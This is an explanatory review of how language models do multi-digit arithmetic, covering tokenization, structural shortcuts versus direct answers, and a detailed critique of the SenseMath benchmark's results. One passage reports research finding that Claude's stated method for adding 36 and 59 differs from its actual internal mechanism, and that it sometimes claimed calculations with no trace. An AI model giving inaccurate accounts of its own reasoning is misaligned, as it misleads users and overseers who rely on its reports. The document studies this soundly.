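# Shortcuts in language-model arithmetic: skipped steps and accuracy as numbers get longer

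## Multi-digit arithmetic, written steps and three kinds of shortcut

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. People routinely use these models to add and multiply, but the way a model produces text doesn't dictate which method it uses. When multiplying two four-digit numbers, it may write out the school method line by line, take advantage of one number being just under 10,000, or give an eight-digit answer with no written steps. The numbers being added or multiplied are called operands, and operand size here means the number of digits in each. Longer operands require more steps in the school method and create more chances for error, so the choice of method matters more as the number of digits grows.

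Researchers have studied how often models take each course as operands get longer and prompts change, and how accuracy changes. They have also studied whether a model can tell which problems have a short route, whether its answer depends on the steps it writes, and what the network computes when it writes none. Wrong answers give some clues to the method, and training experiments test whether a model can learn to skip the written steps and still answer correctly. The word "shortcut" appears throughout this work, with at least three meanings.

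### Column addition and long multiplication

Column addition lines up the numbers by place value and works from right to left. For 147 + 255, the ones column gives 7 + 5 = 12, so one writes 2 and adds the 1, called the carry, to the next column. The tens column gives 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1 again. The hundreds column gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 402.

147 + 255 is 402, but 147 + 252 is 399, so changing the ones digit of one operand changes every digit of the answer. This happens because the digits in the middle column add up to 9, so a carry from the ones column causes another carry into the hundreds column. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) uses 147 + 255 to illustrate the trouble this causes for anything that has to produce the hundreds digit first. A run of columns that add up to 9 can be as long as the numbers themselves.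 For example, 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, and adding 1 to either operand makes the total 100,000.

Long multiplication takes more work than addition, which needs only one column total per digit. It multiplies one operand by each digit of the other, taken at its place value, and adds the results, called partial products. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) gives the example 47 × 36. The partial products are 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, and their sum is 1,692. Computing them takes four single-digit multiplications. Two n-digit operands need n² of these, so four-digit operands take 16 and eight-digit operands take 64.

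It helps to sort the digit products by the column they fall in. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, do this by numbering the digits of each operand from the right, starting at 0. The product of digit i of one operand and digit j of the other belongs to column i + j. If sₖ is the sum of all the digit products in column k, and rₖ₋₁ is the carry arriving from the column to its right, then

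- the answer's digit is cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, the last digit of the column's total;
- the outgoing carry is rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋, which is whatever remains of the total once that last digit is gone.

Here is the whole calculation for 4,386 × 2,757.

| Column | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ones) | 6×7 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
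| 1 | 6×5 + 8×7 | 86 | 4 | 90 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 6×7 + 8×5 + 3×7 | 103 | 9 | 112 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 6×2 + 8×7 + 3×5 + 4×7 | 111 | 11 | 122 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 8×2 + 3×7 + 4×5 | 57 | 12 | 69 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 3×2 + 4×7 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 4×2 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The digits, read from the bottom row up, form 12,092,202. The ones digit depends on a single product, 6 × 7. The middle columns have the most products to add and receive the largest carries, which in multiplication can be well above 1. The leading digit depends on everything to its right, because carries pass from each column to the next.

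### How a model writes a number

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 group digits in threes, while Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 give each digit its own token. For Claude and Gemini, they inferred this largely from how the token count rises with a number's length. Some older vocabularies were less consistent. GPT-3's, for example, had tokens for only some three-digit strings.

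The OpenAI models group digits from the left, which makes arithmetic awkward because the groups in the operands and the answer may not line up by place value. Without commas, 4386 becomes 438 and 6, 2757 becomes 275 and 7, and their product becomes 120, 922 and 02. The last group of each operand holds only the ones digit, but the last group of the product also holds the tens. Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that commas change the grouping. Without them, 8302080 splits into 830, 208 and 0. With them, 8,302,080 splits into 8, 302 and 080, with the commas in between, so groups of the same place value line up.

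The network produces its output one token at a time. A forward pass runs the text so far through the network's layers and assigns a probability to each possible next token; the software picks one, appends it, and starts another pass. Writing 12092202 takes eight passes with single-digit tokens and three with three-digit tokens. In both cases the highest digits come out first, but carries start from the lowest. A model with three-digit tokens has to begin with 120, and the 0 is right only if the carry out of column 4 is right, which depends on the columns below it.

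The low columns often don't affect the leading digit, but they can, so a rule that ignores them is unreliable. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) gives two consecutive 20-digit numbers whose squares begin with 9 and 1. The same happens with the four-digit numbers 3,162 and 3,163, whose squares are 9,998,244 and 10,004,569.

A model can avoid the problem by writing out its steps. Whatever it writes becomes input to later passes, so it can write down the partial products, add them in writing from right to left, and then copy out the result. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models trained to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and their makers often hide it from the user.

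A direct answer is one with no intermediate steps in any output, visible or hidden. Bie and colleagues gave models addition problems with the instruction "Write just the answer", but an instruction like that governs only the reply the user sees. A reasoning model can follow it and still work through the sum in hidden output. A bare number is also not a direct answer if software did the sum. One system in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, usually ran a short Python script.

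The usual measure of success for any method is exact accuracy, the share of answers in which every digit is right. Grading rules differ slightly on what counts as the answer. Bie and colleagues remove commas, find the run of digits in the reply closest to the true sum, and require a perfect match, so a reply that gives the correct number and then changes to a wrong one still passes. Close answers get no credit. For the product in the table, 12,092,302 scores the same as 7, even though it is off by less than one part in 100,000.

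### Three things called a shortcut

Take 9,998 × 3,434. The column method needs sixteen digit products, most of them with carries. But 9,998 is 10,000 − 2, so

9,998 × 3,434 = 34,340,000 − 6,868 = 34,333,132.

To multiply 3,434 by 9,998, one can append four zeros to 3,434 and subtract twice 3,434. The doubling involves no carries, so the subtraction is the only step that takes much work. This is a structural shortcut, a valid method that uses a feature of the particular numbers to avoid most of the computation. The definition follows *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of problems with and without such features. The shortcut avoids more work as the numbers get longer. For 99,999,998 × 34,343,434, the column method needs 64 digit products, while the shortcut still takes a doubling and a subtraction.

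Neither 4,386 nor 2,757 is close to a power of ten, so 4,386 × 2,757 doesn't allow the same shortcut. It has the same form and length as 9,998 × 3,434, which makes it a natural control for that problem. If a model does better on 9,998 × 3,434 than on the control, operand length cannot be the reason.

Other authors use "shortcut" to mean giving a direct answer, as defined above, without writing out the working. This counts as a shortcut whether or not the numbers have any helpful feature.

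The last kind of shortcut is an internal heuristic, a partial or approximate rule inside the network that favours some answers over others but doesn't determine the answer by itself. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, that becomes strongly active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of 158 along with other numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and 158 gets the highest score because many neurons each raise it slightly. Nikankin and colleagues contrast this with working through the defined steps of an algorithm and with recalling a stored answer.

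Gambardella and colleagues suspect something similar in multiplication. The models they tested often got the first digit of 592 × 392 right without written steps. They think the network is probably, in effect, computing 600 × 400, but they infer this from the models' behaviour and did not observe it inside the network.

The same rules give only three of the eight digits in the product 4,386 × 2,757. Rounding gives 4,400 × 2,800 = 12,320,000, so the product should start with 12. The ones digits give 6 × 7 = 42, so it must end in 2. The five middle digits remain unknown, which leaves 100,000 possible answers. Even the leading 12 is partly luck, because 4,351 × 2,751 also rounds to 4,400 × 2,800 but equals 11,969,601.

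This kind of approximation can be enough when the operands are short. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude uses two parallel paths to add 36 and 59, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the last digit and an estimate that narrows the sum to such a range are enough to identify 95. This method does not extend to eight-digit products.

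### Why one kind does not imply another

It is tempting to treat a direct answer as a guess and a written solution as a calculation. Neither holds in general.

Bai and colleagues studied a small network that multiplies four-digit numbers with no written steps and gets every digit right on 100% of problems. They traced which digits its components read and found that the first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer collects the pairs needed for each column. This is roughly the procedure in the table above, carried out without writing down the steps. The result shows that a direct answer can come from an exact procedure, but it is poor evidence about what a general-purpose chatbot does. The network had only this task to learn, and it reads operands and writes answers with the lowest digit first, so its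 output runs in the same direction as the carries.

A model's written explanation can also misreport how it got an answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to compute the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which their tools found no trace. The tools capture only a fraction of what the network does, so they could have missed it. The evidence is stronger for 36 + 59, because the researchers found a mechanism that differs from Claude's account. Asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1, which is valid arithmetic but not the mechanism they found.

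Even when a model writes out every step of a column multiplication, it gives some answers directly. It writes "6 × 7 = 42" without showing any working, and the network may have recalled the 42 or assembled it from heuristics. Written steps break a large product into pieces small enough for the model to get right in one step, but they don't show how the network computes each piece.

Structural shortcuts are just as hard to detect from an answer alone. A model that replies only "34,333,132" may have used the subtraction internally or some other method. The shortcut usage rate therefore covers only written solutions, and is the share that a judge, often another language model, classifies as using a shortcut instead of full computation.

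### Borderline cases

A model might begin 4,386 × 2,757 by splitting 4,386 into 4,000 + 300 + 80 + 6. This is easier to follow than columns of carries, but it saves no work, because multiplying the four parts by 2,757 still takes sixteen digit products. The Common Core State Standards' *Glossary*, a reference for US school mathematics, separates a computation algorithm, which gives the correct result in every case if one carries out the steps correctly, from a computation strategy, which a person may choose for specific problems. Splitting by place value works for every number, so it counts as an algorithm and not a structural shortcut. If the operand were 4,006, the split would need only eight digit products, but the column method would skip the zeros as well.

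Rounding to 4,400 × 2,800 reduces the work to the four single-digit products in 44 × 28, but the result is off by 227,798. It is not a valid way to get an exact product, so it also fails the definition, though it would work for picking the right option from four widely spaced ones. Zhuang and colleagues exclude a very similar step, rounding 5,374 × 2,169 to 5,400 × 2,200, for a different reason. It still leaves a multi-digit multiplication. However, their instructions to the judging model are looser and list approximation and skipped calculation steps among the signs of a shortcut. A usage rate from such a judge can therefore include solutions that the strict definition would exclude.

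Rounding followed by a correction is exact, so its value as a shortcut depends on how much work it saves. For example, 4,386 × 2,757 can be rewritten as 4,400 × 2,757 − 14 × 2,757, the same form as the short route for 9,998. This gives 12,130,800 − 38,598 = 12,092,202. Each term takes eight digit products, so the total is sixteen, the same as in long multiplication, plus a subtraction.

A terse solution can also mislead a judge looking for skipped steps. If a model writes only 8,772,000 + 3,070,200 + 219,300 + 30,702 = 12,092,202, the judge might well flag it for leaving out all the carries. But the four numbers being added are the ordinary partial products, so the model has written its steps briefly without using any feature of the operands.

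No control item is perfectly free of shortcuts either, so "no shortcut" in practice means no shortcut of the kind under test. For 4,386 × 2,757, someone practised in mental arithmetic might notice that 2,757 is 2,750 + 7 and that 2,750 is a quarter of 11,000. Multiplying 4,386 by 11,000 gives 48,246,000, a quarter of that is 12,061,500, and adding 7 × 4,386 = 30,702 gives the answer. This is less work than sixteen digit products, but it is much more work than a single subtraction and much harder to notice.

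## How often models use number shortcuts as operands grow, and what it does to accuracy

The most direct evidence comes from SenseMath, the benchmark of problems with and without structural shortcuts. Zhuang and colleagues gave its 4,800 multiple-choice items to five models under three prompts, then scored the answers and classified the methods. "Shortcut" here means a structural shortcut, but the usage rate also includes estimates and skipped steps, because the judge that classified the methods counted them as shortcuts. "Labelled answers" are all the answers the judge classified as shortcuts, whether or not they use any feature of the numbers.

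### Longer numbers, same shortcut

The items come in 1,600 families, 50 for each combination of eight categories and four operand sizes (2, 4, 8 and 16 digits). Each family has a strong variant with a clear shortcut, a weak variant with a less helpful one, and a control. Each pairing of size and variant therefore has 400 items. A rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

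One strong item is 98 × 34, with the options 3,322, 3,342, 3,332 and 3,352. The shortcut gives 3,400 − 68 = 3,332. In the cancellation category, 71 + 28 − 27 reduces to 71 + 1. The options for 70 × 16 are 1,123, 1,119, 1,121 and 1,120, and only 1,120 ends in 0, as every multiple of 70 must. Some other categories don't require an exact sum or product. In one, the model compares two fractions and can check how close each is to 1/2 instead of cross-multiplying. The benchmark's averages combine all of these categories.

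Zhuang and colleagues lengthen an item by using bigger numbers while keeping the feature that makes the problem easy. In 3,456 + 7,891 − 7,889, the last two numbers differ by 2, and two sixteen-digit numbers can also differ by 2. The shortcut saves the most work in multiplication, where the column method needs 256 digit products at 16 digits. The shortcut for a number just below a power of ten also gets a bit harder, because the subtraction starts from a 32-digit number and there are more digits to copy. Still, a model that takes the shortcut should lose accuracy slowly as the numbers grow, while a model that computes all the digit products should lose it fast.

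The control operands are meant to be awkward, with last two digits between 25 and 75 and no multiples of ten or numbers close to round ones. The published examples don't always follow this rule. One control is 47 × 40, which is just 47 × 4 with a zero added. Another is 33 × 87, with the options 3,031, 2,973, 3,187 and 2,871. The paper says that elimination is impossible here, but the answer must end in 1, because 3 × 7 = 21, and must be a multiple of 3, because 33 is. Only 2,871 meets both conditions. An answer to a control item that is labelled as a shortcut may therefore be sound.

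### The prompts and the models

The step-by-step prompt tells the model to show its reasoning and then pick a letter, but doesn't specify a method. The number-sense prompt restricts the model to "only easy calculations" and tells it to rely on intuition, number sense and estimation, without naming any shortcut. The strict prompt forbids estimation, rounding and shortcuts, and requires the model to do every computation digit by digit.

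The number-sense prompt includes an explicit instruction to estimate, and the judge counts estimation as a shortcut, so a model can greatly increase its shortcut usage rate just by following the prompt. The step-by-step prompt is a better guide to what models do when nobody suggests a method.

The five models were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. The 8B models have about 8 billion parameters and are the smallest open models in the group. Each model answered every item once per prompt, always taking the most probable next token, with a limit of 512 tokens. GPT-4.1-mini was also the judge that classified all the solutions, including its own.

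### Usage and accuracy by operand size

These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini. Each cell gives the usage rate and then the accuracy, both in percent.

| Prompt | Items | 2 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits | 16 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | strong | 16 / 99 | 20 / 88 | 46 / 80 | 57 / 74 |
| | weak | 7 / 99 | 4 / 89 | 22 / 72 | 34 / 58 |
| | control | 7 / 99 | 1 / 76 | 37 / 65 | 48 / 60 |
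| Number sense | strong | 70 / 100 | 68 / 96 | 80 / 95 | 87 / 86 |
| | weak | 58 / 100 | 50 / 94 | 66 / 86 | 86 / 70 |
| | control | 62 / 100 | 70 / 83 | 78 / 83 | 87 / 69 |
| Strict | strong | 6 / 100 | 9 / 91 | 18 / 60 | 26 / 55 |
| | weak | 0 / 99 | 0 / 90 | 1 / 54 | 13 / 35 |
| | control | 0 / 100 | 0 / 90 | 0 / 29 | 26 / 36 |

On strong items under the step-by-step prompt, shortcut use rises from 16% to 57% as the operands grow from 2 to 16 digits, while accuracy falls from 99% to 74%. The number-sense prompt raises accuracy by 1, 8, 15 and 12 points at the four operand sizes, from smallest to largest. Two-digit problems have almost no room for improvement, so larger gains appear only once accuracy under the step-by-step prompt starts to fall.

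The paper's headline claim is that models spontaneously use shortcuts in fewer than 40% of cases. This is true at four digits, where the five models range from 20% to 39% on strong items, but at 16 digits the range is 37% to 59%.

The strict prompt does surprisingly well at four digits. With it, GPT-4.1-mini gets 90% of control items right, compared with 83% with the number-sense prompt and 76% with the step-by-step one. Even on strong items, GPT-4o-mini scores higher with the strict prompt (90.5%) than with the number-sense prompt (84.5%). At this size, writing out all the work can raise accuracy as much as taking the shortcut does, and part of the number-sense gain may be due to carelessness in the ordinary step-by-step solutions. At eight digits the strict prompt stops working, probably partly because of the token limit.

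For the other four models, the next table shows accuracy in percent under the step-by-step prompt and then under the number-sense prompt.

| Model | Items | 2 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits | 16 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | strong | 88 → 92 | 78 → 84 | 75 → 82 | 67 → 70 |
| | control | 85 → 87 | 65 → 63 | 55 → 62 | 46 → 51 |
| Qwen3-30B | strong | 100 → 100 | 68 → 73 | 57 → 74 | 48 → 60 |
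| | control | 98 → 100 | 56 → 56 | 47 → 52 | 31 → 44 |
| Qwen3-8B | strong | 97 → 98 | 74 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 56 → 56 |
| | control | 98 → 95 | 65 → 53 | 59 → 52 | 50 → 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | strong | 82 → 74 | 66 → 59 | 62 → 57 | 51 → 55 |
| | control | 80 → 68 | 58 → 55 | 51 → 50 | 33 → 42 |

Qwen3-30B's accuracy rises a lot on long strong items, and GPT-4o-mini's rises a little. The 8B models mostly gain nothing or lose accuracy, even though they follow the prompt. On four-digit control items, Qwen3-8B's usage rate jumps from 25% to 88%, and its accuracy drops by 12 points. At 16 digits, 98% of its control answers are labelled as using a shortcut and only 34% are right, when picking a letter at random would get 25%. These results fit Zhuang and colleagues' conclusion that models of this size attempt shortcuts indiscriminately and can't carry them out reliably.

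Zhuang and colleagues summarize the pattern differently on their project page, writing that the number-sense prompt raises shortcut use everywhere but the strategies succeed only where a valid shortcut exists. GPT-4.1-mini's results don't fit that summary well. Averaged over the four sizes, the model gains 9 points on both strong items and controls, and at eight digits it gains more on controls (18 points) than on strong items (15 points). In the paper, they interpret this as a sign that the model reasons better under the prompt and doesn't apply shortcuts blindly.

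On the eight-digit controls with the number-sense prompt, the judge labels 78% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers as shortcuts, and 83% of all its answers are right. Even if every unlabelled answer is right, those account for only 22 of the 83 percentage points. The other 61 must come from labelled answers, so at least 78% of the labelled answers are right, even though these items should offer no shortcut. Either the model finds shortcuts that the designers missed, or it estimates well enough to choose among four options, or the judge labels calculations as shortcuts.

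### Do models discover shortcuts or fall back on estimates?

Zhuang and colleagues suggest that models increasingly discover shortcuts on their own as problems get harder. They base this on the rise in shortcut use on strong items under the step-by-step prompt. The control items provide a test of this claim.

If longer numbers make a model look for a shortcut, shortcut use should rise on strong items, which have one, stay low on controls, and fall in between on weak items. If they instead make the model stop calculating and estimate, shortcut use should rise on all three, because any number can be rounded.

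GPT-4.1-mini's results look much more like estimation. Between 2 and 16 digits, its shortcut usage rises by 41 points on both strong items and controls. At 16 digits, its usage is lower on weak items (34%) than on controls (48%), even though weak items are supposed to contain a shortcut and controls are not. The same is true of Qwen3-30B at 16 digits (42% on weak items, 52% on controls) and Qwen3-8B at eight digits (26% and 44%).

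The other two models fit the discovery reading better, because their shortcut usage rises modestly on strong items, where the shortcuts are, and barely changes on controls. From two digits to sixteen, GPT-4o-mini's usage goes from 28% to 37% on strong items and from 24% to 22% on controls. Llama-3.1-8B's usage goes from 26% to 40% on strong items and from 25% to 26% on controls.

There is also good evidence that GPT-4.1-mini sometimes finds real shortcuts. At four digits under the step-by-step prompt, its usage rate is 20% on strong items and 1% on controls. At eight digits under the strict prompt, the rates are 18% and 0%, so it sometimes takes a shortcut against instructions, but only where one exists. At 16 digits under the strict prompt, the difference disappears, with a rate of 26% on both. The transcripts also contain clear cases from other models. GPT-4o-mini noticed partway through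 a step-by-step solution that 7,891 − 7,889 is 2, and Qwen3-30B rewrote 99 × 37 as (100 − 1) × 37 without any hint.

Subtracting the control rate from the strong rate roughly measures how much of the usage depends on the feature. For GPT-4.1-mini under the step-by-step prompt, the difference is 9, 19, 9 and 9 points at the four sizes, so it does not grow with length. These published rates don't rule out growing discovery, because estimates and real shortcuts get the same label. For example, at 16 digits the model might estimate on half of the controls, and use a real shortcut on the matching strong items where it would otherwise have estimated. Those real shortcuts would not add to the difference.

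A third explanation is that the model writes out less of its work. If it multiplies two eight-digit numbers and gives the product with hardly any working, the judge may label the answer a shortcut because it skips steps, even though it rounds nothing. Longer numbers need more written work, so the model can leave out more, and shortcut use would again rise on every variant.

### Why accuracy doesn't settle the question

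Accuracy doesn't reliably separate real shortcuts from estimates. The items are multiple choice, so a model with an inexact estimate can still pick the right answer if the estimate is closer to that option than to the others.

With two-digit operands, the answer options are close enough together that rounding alone can lead to the wrong one. Rounding 98 × 34 to 100 × 34 gives 3,400, and the nearest option is 3,352, which is wrong. To get the correct answer, 3,332, a model must also subtract 68.

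For longer arithmetic items, the second half of the digits is the same in every option. This prevents a model from picking the answer by its ending, but it also puts all the differences in the first half, where estimates are most useful. Whether an estimate leads to the right option then depends on how far apart the options are. For example, 9,998 × 3,434 = 34,333,132, and rounding 9,998 up to 10,000 gives 34,340,000. If one of the wrong options is 34,343,132, the estimate is closer to that than to the right answer. If the nearest wrong options are 34,133,132 and 34,533,132, the estimate is closest to the right answer.

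Estimates are also more accurate on strong items. Rounding 98 to 100 changes it by about 2%, and rounding 9,998 to 10,000 changes it by 0.02%. For the control 4,386 × 2,757, rounding each operand to two digits changes the product by 1.9%. So a model that only estimates should score higher on strong items than on controls, and that gap could grow with length. At 16 digits, GPT-4.1-mini scored 74% on strong items and 60% on controls, and both readings predict a lead for strong items.

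Zhuang and colleagues checked the items with a simple program that applies each category's heuristic without exact arithmetic. It got at least 70% of strong items right, so inexact methods are enough for most of them. On controls it got about 25% right, which is chance, so GPT-4.1-mini's success there is harder to explain by crude rounding. The model must be estimating more finely than the program does, finding other shortcuts like the one for 33 × 87, or doing real calculation that the judge labels as a shortcut anyway.

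The results don't break accuracy down by method. At 16 digits under the step-by-step prompt, 57% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers to strong items are labelled as shortcuts and 74% of all its answers to those items are right, so the accuracy of the labelled answers could be anywhere from 54% to 100%. With the individual responses, a researcher could sort the labelled answers into exact shortcuts, estimates and skipped steps, and score each group. Zhuang and colleagues have released the items under an open licence, so repeating the experiment this way would take little effort.

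### How far to trust the usage rate

To check the judge, one person classified 100 responses to four-digit items. The sample had five responses for each of the 20 combinations of model (five), prompt (step-by-step or number-sense) and item type (strong or control). The person's and the judge's usage rates for these combinations had a correlation of 0.85 and differed by 18.7 points on average.

The correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the person and the judge both found far more shortcuts under the number-sense prompt. That alone produces a high correlation, even if they disagree about which responses within a prompt are shortcuts. With five responses per combination, the human rate changes in steps of 20 points, so a gap of 18.7 points is about one response in five. Some of that gap is sampling noise.

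The person also found more shortcuts overall than the judge did, 40% under the step-by-step prompt and 88% under the number-sense prompt. The paper compares these rates with the judge's ranges of 20–39% and 68–86%, but those ranges cover only strong items, while the human sample also included controls. Averaged over strong items and controls, the judge's rates at four digits are about 26% and 79%.

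Many of the disagreements concern rounding to numbers other than powers of ten, such as 4,770 to 4,800. The person called this a shortcut, but the judge often called it computation, despite instructions to count estimation as a shortcut. Zhuang and colleagues therefore describe their usage rates as conservative lower bounds. That may be right if the definition includes estimates, but the rates could well be too high for exact structural shortcuts. The number-sense prompt has a large effect under either classifier, but the check covers only numbers up to four digits, and the discovery question depends on what happens at eight and sixteen.

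### The token limit and the mix of categories

SenseMath's limit of 512 tokens is tight for long multiplication. At ten tokens per digit product, probably a low estimate, multiplying two eight-digit numbers would take 640 tokens before any addition, and two sixteen-digit numbers would take 2,560. A model can save space by writing each partial product in one line, but then it has to get a long line right without intermediate steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that language models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens to solve a single calculation when they were free to reason at length, roughly ten to sixty times the SenseMath limit.

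Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the open models ran out of tokens on 30–60% of items under the strict prompt. A response cut off early has no answer letter and presumably scores zero, so accuracy can fall to 25% or below without any guessing. This may be why Qwen3-30B drops from about 90% at two digits to 20–26% at four. The strict-prompt results are therefore weak evidence of how well these models can do a long calculation.

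The limit may also inflate the benefit of the number-sense prompt. If some step-by-step solutions get cut off at 8 or 16 digits, any prompt that makes the model write less will help, whether or not the problem has a shortcut. GPT-4.1-mini gained equally on strong items and controls, which these cutoffs would explain about as well as better reasoning would. Rerunning both prompts with a much higher limit would distinguish the two explanations.

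The 25% chance level matters most for the lowest accuracies. If a model either solves a question or guesses evenly among four options, the share it solves is (accuracy − 25%) / 75%. By this formula, Qwen3-30B's 31% accuracy on sixteen-digit controls under the step-by-step prompt corresponds to solving about 8% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's 60% corresponds to 47%. The formula is crude because a model that can rule out one or two options guesses correctly more than 25% of the time.

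The gain also varies widely between categories. At eight digits, the number-sense prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on the fraction comparisons from 32% to 84%, and on the option-elimination items by 26 points. If these figures are for strong items, the two categories contribute nearly 10 of the 15 points in the average gain, since each is an eighth of the benchmark, and the other six together contribute about 5. For GPT-4o-mini, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy in the magnitude-estimation category, where the operands are already near round numbers. The gain from using a shortcut on an exact product is therefore probably smaller than the 15-point average.

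### Evidence from other models

No one appears to have published a replication of SenseMath on newer models. The closest independent test of method choice is by Balter and colleagues, who used Qwen3-VL-30B and Qwen3-VL-235B, which accept both images and text. They built multiplication problems for which one of three methods clearly took the least work: column multiplication, splitting by place value, or rounding and then correcting. For example, rounding and then correcting turns 49 × 51 into 50² − 1.

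For each problem, they measured the probability the model assigned to a short opening announcing each method, such as "Round & adjust", rather than counting the methods used in written solutions. Both models favoured splitting by place value overall. On 144 held-out problems, the favoured method matched the one the problem was designed for in 28.5% to 34% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the problem was presented as text or as an image. Choosing at random among three methods would give about 33%, so by this measure the models showed no sign of fitting the method to the numbers.

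That agrees with the low spontaneous usage in SenseMath, but the measure is indirect. A model may assign a low probability to an announcement because of its wording and still use the method it announces. For the smaller model on text problems, the three methods' scores were also nearly tied, so calling one of them favoured overstates the preference.

The newest models are far more accurate than the five in SenseMath, and how much a model writes seems to affect accuracy a great deal. In the accuracy tests by Balter and colleagues, where models had to give the product itself, the curve fitted for GPT-5.4 implies about 68% accuracy on four-digit operands without zeros and less than 1% on five-digit ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes until around ten digits, but it used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of algebraic reasoning,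 found that smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four-digit multiplication, frontier models stayed above 50% through eight digits, and every model failed at fifteen.

By October 2026 that ceiling was gone. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on products of 2- to 20-digit numbers and sums of 10 to 1,000 digits, with a limit of 32,768 output tokens, 64 times the limit in SenseMath. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right and erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Five open-weight models did worse, mostly because they ran out of tokens on the long problems.

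The three strongest models' accuracy on those products was already perfect, so a shortcut could not have raised it, though it could have saved tokens. Mohsenvand scored only the answers, so the results don't show whether any of the models would multiply by 99,999,998 with one subtraction or work through all 64 digit products.

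## Whether models can tell when a shortcut applies

A model that can carry out a shortcut may still be bad at choosing when to use one. "Shortcut" here means a structural shortcut, though some of the tests below also count estimates as shortcuts.

### How people choose a method

Psychologists have studied this kind of choice in people since the 1980s. *A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025) summarises the best-known account, Robert Siegler's strategy choice theory. In this theory, a child gradually builds associations between a problem and its possible answers, so 2 + 3 might at first suggest 3, 4 and 5. The child answers from memory if they are confident enough in one answer. Otherwise they use a slower method, such as counting on their fingers, and the result strengthens the right association.

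Adults also choose their method to suit the problem. In *Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication*, Siegler and Lemaire (1997) had 20- and 70-year-olds multiply multi-digit numbers in their heads, on paper or with a calculator, with a free choice of method in some conditions and no choice in others. The no-choice conditions matter because people who choose freely may save one method for the easy problems, which makes it look better than it is. Differences in speed and accuracy between the methods were the strongest predictor of what people chose, and people did better when they had a choice.

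By this standard, a good choice is the method that works best for the person solving the problem, even if another method has fewer steps. Fagginger Auer, Hickendorff and van Putten (2018), in *Training Can Increase Students' Choices for Written Solution Strategies and Performance*, distinguish these two definitions and add a third that also includes the setting, such as a time limit. In SenseMath, whether a shortcut is a good choice depends only on the problem.

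In *Flexibility and Adaptivity in Arithmetic Strategy Use*, Hickendorff (2022) gave 147 Dutch third-graders subtractions such as 82 − 76, where counting up from 76 is quick, and 68 − 19, where one can subtract 20 and add 1. On the problems designed for these shortcuts, 95% of the children never used them. But when the children had to solve such problems both with and without the shortcut, counting up was the faster way to a correct answer only 19% of the time, and rounding only 39%. Many of the children who ignored the shortcuts were therefore using the method that worked better for them.

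Hickendorff also showed the children four worked solutions to each of four problems and asked which was best. Nearly half picked the shortcut at least once, which she takes as a sign of hidden knowledge. But 68% would have done so by picking at random, so the children seem to have preferred the ordinary methods.

Older children don't use shortcuts much either. In *Dutch sixth graders' use of shortcut strategies in solving multidigit arithmetic problems* (Hickendorff, 2017), 648 twelve-year-olds used them on 6% to 21% of problems designed to invite them, such as 7 × 54.95, which is 385 − 0.35. Telling the children to look for a clever method helped in addition and multiplication but not in subtraction or division, and shortcuts were no more accurate than standard methods. In *Children's Arithmetic Strategy Use and Strategy Change* (Sievert, Hickendorff and colleagues, 2025), which studied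 1,947 German pupils, the category that includes shortcuts made up 3.9% of solutions in grade 3 and 2.0% in grade 4. The tasks and scoring differ too much for a close comparison, but the 20–39% that SenseMath's five models reached on four-digit items is not obviously low.

### Asking models whether a shortcut would help

Zhuang and colleagues asked the models directly whether they could solve each problem "significantly faster using mental math or a clever observation" than by computing step by step. The right answer was yes for strong items and no for controls. These are the results on 251 items, in percent.

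| Model | "Yes" on strong items | "Yes" on controls | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 89 | 84 | 65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 100 | 65 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 | 79 | 61 |

GPT-4o-mini answered yes to every item and scored 66%, because yes was correct for about two thirds of them. No other model scored higher. The largest gap between strong items and controls was 5 points, which could easily be due to chance with this many items.

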